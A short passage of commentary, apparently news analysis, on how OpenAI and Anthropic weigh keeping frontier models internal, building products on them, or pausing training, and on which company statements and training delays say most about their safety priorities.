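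Both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, build products on them for particular kinds of work without giving customers the models themselves, or stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson responded to the story by saying that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. This points to a weakness in asking advisers only whether to release a model. Even if the safety team won that argument, the company might still use a dangerous model for its own research, and its leader might never have heard about the risks of doing so.

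OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model in order to improve security. The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the statement about what it might do, because the statement commits it to nothing, while losing training time sets back a company in a race.
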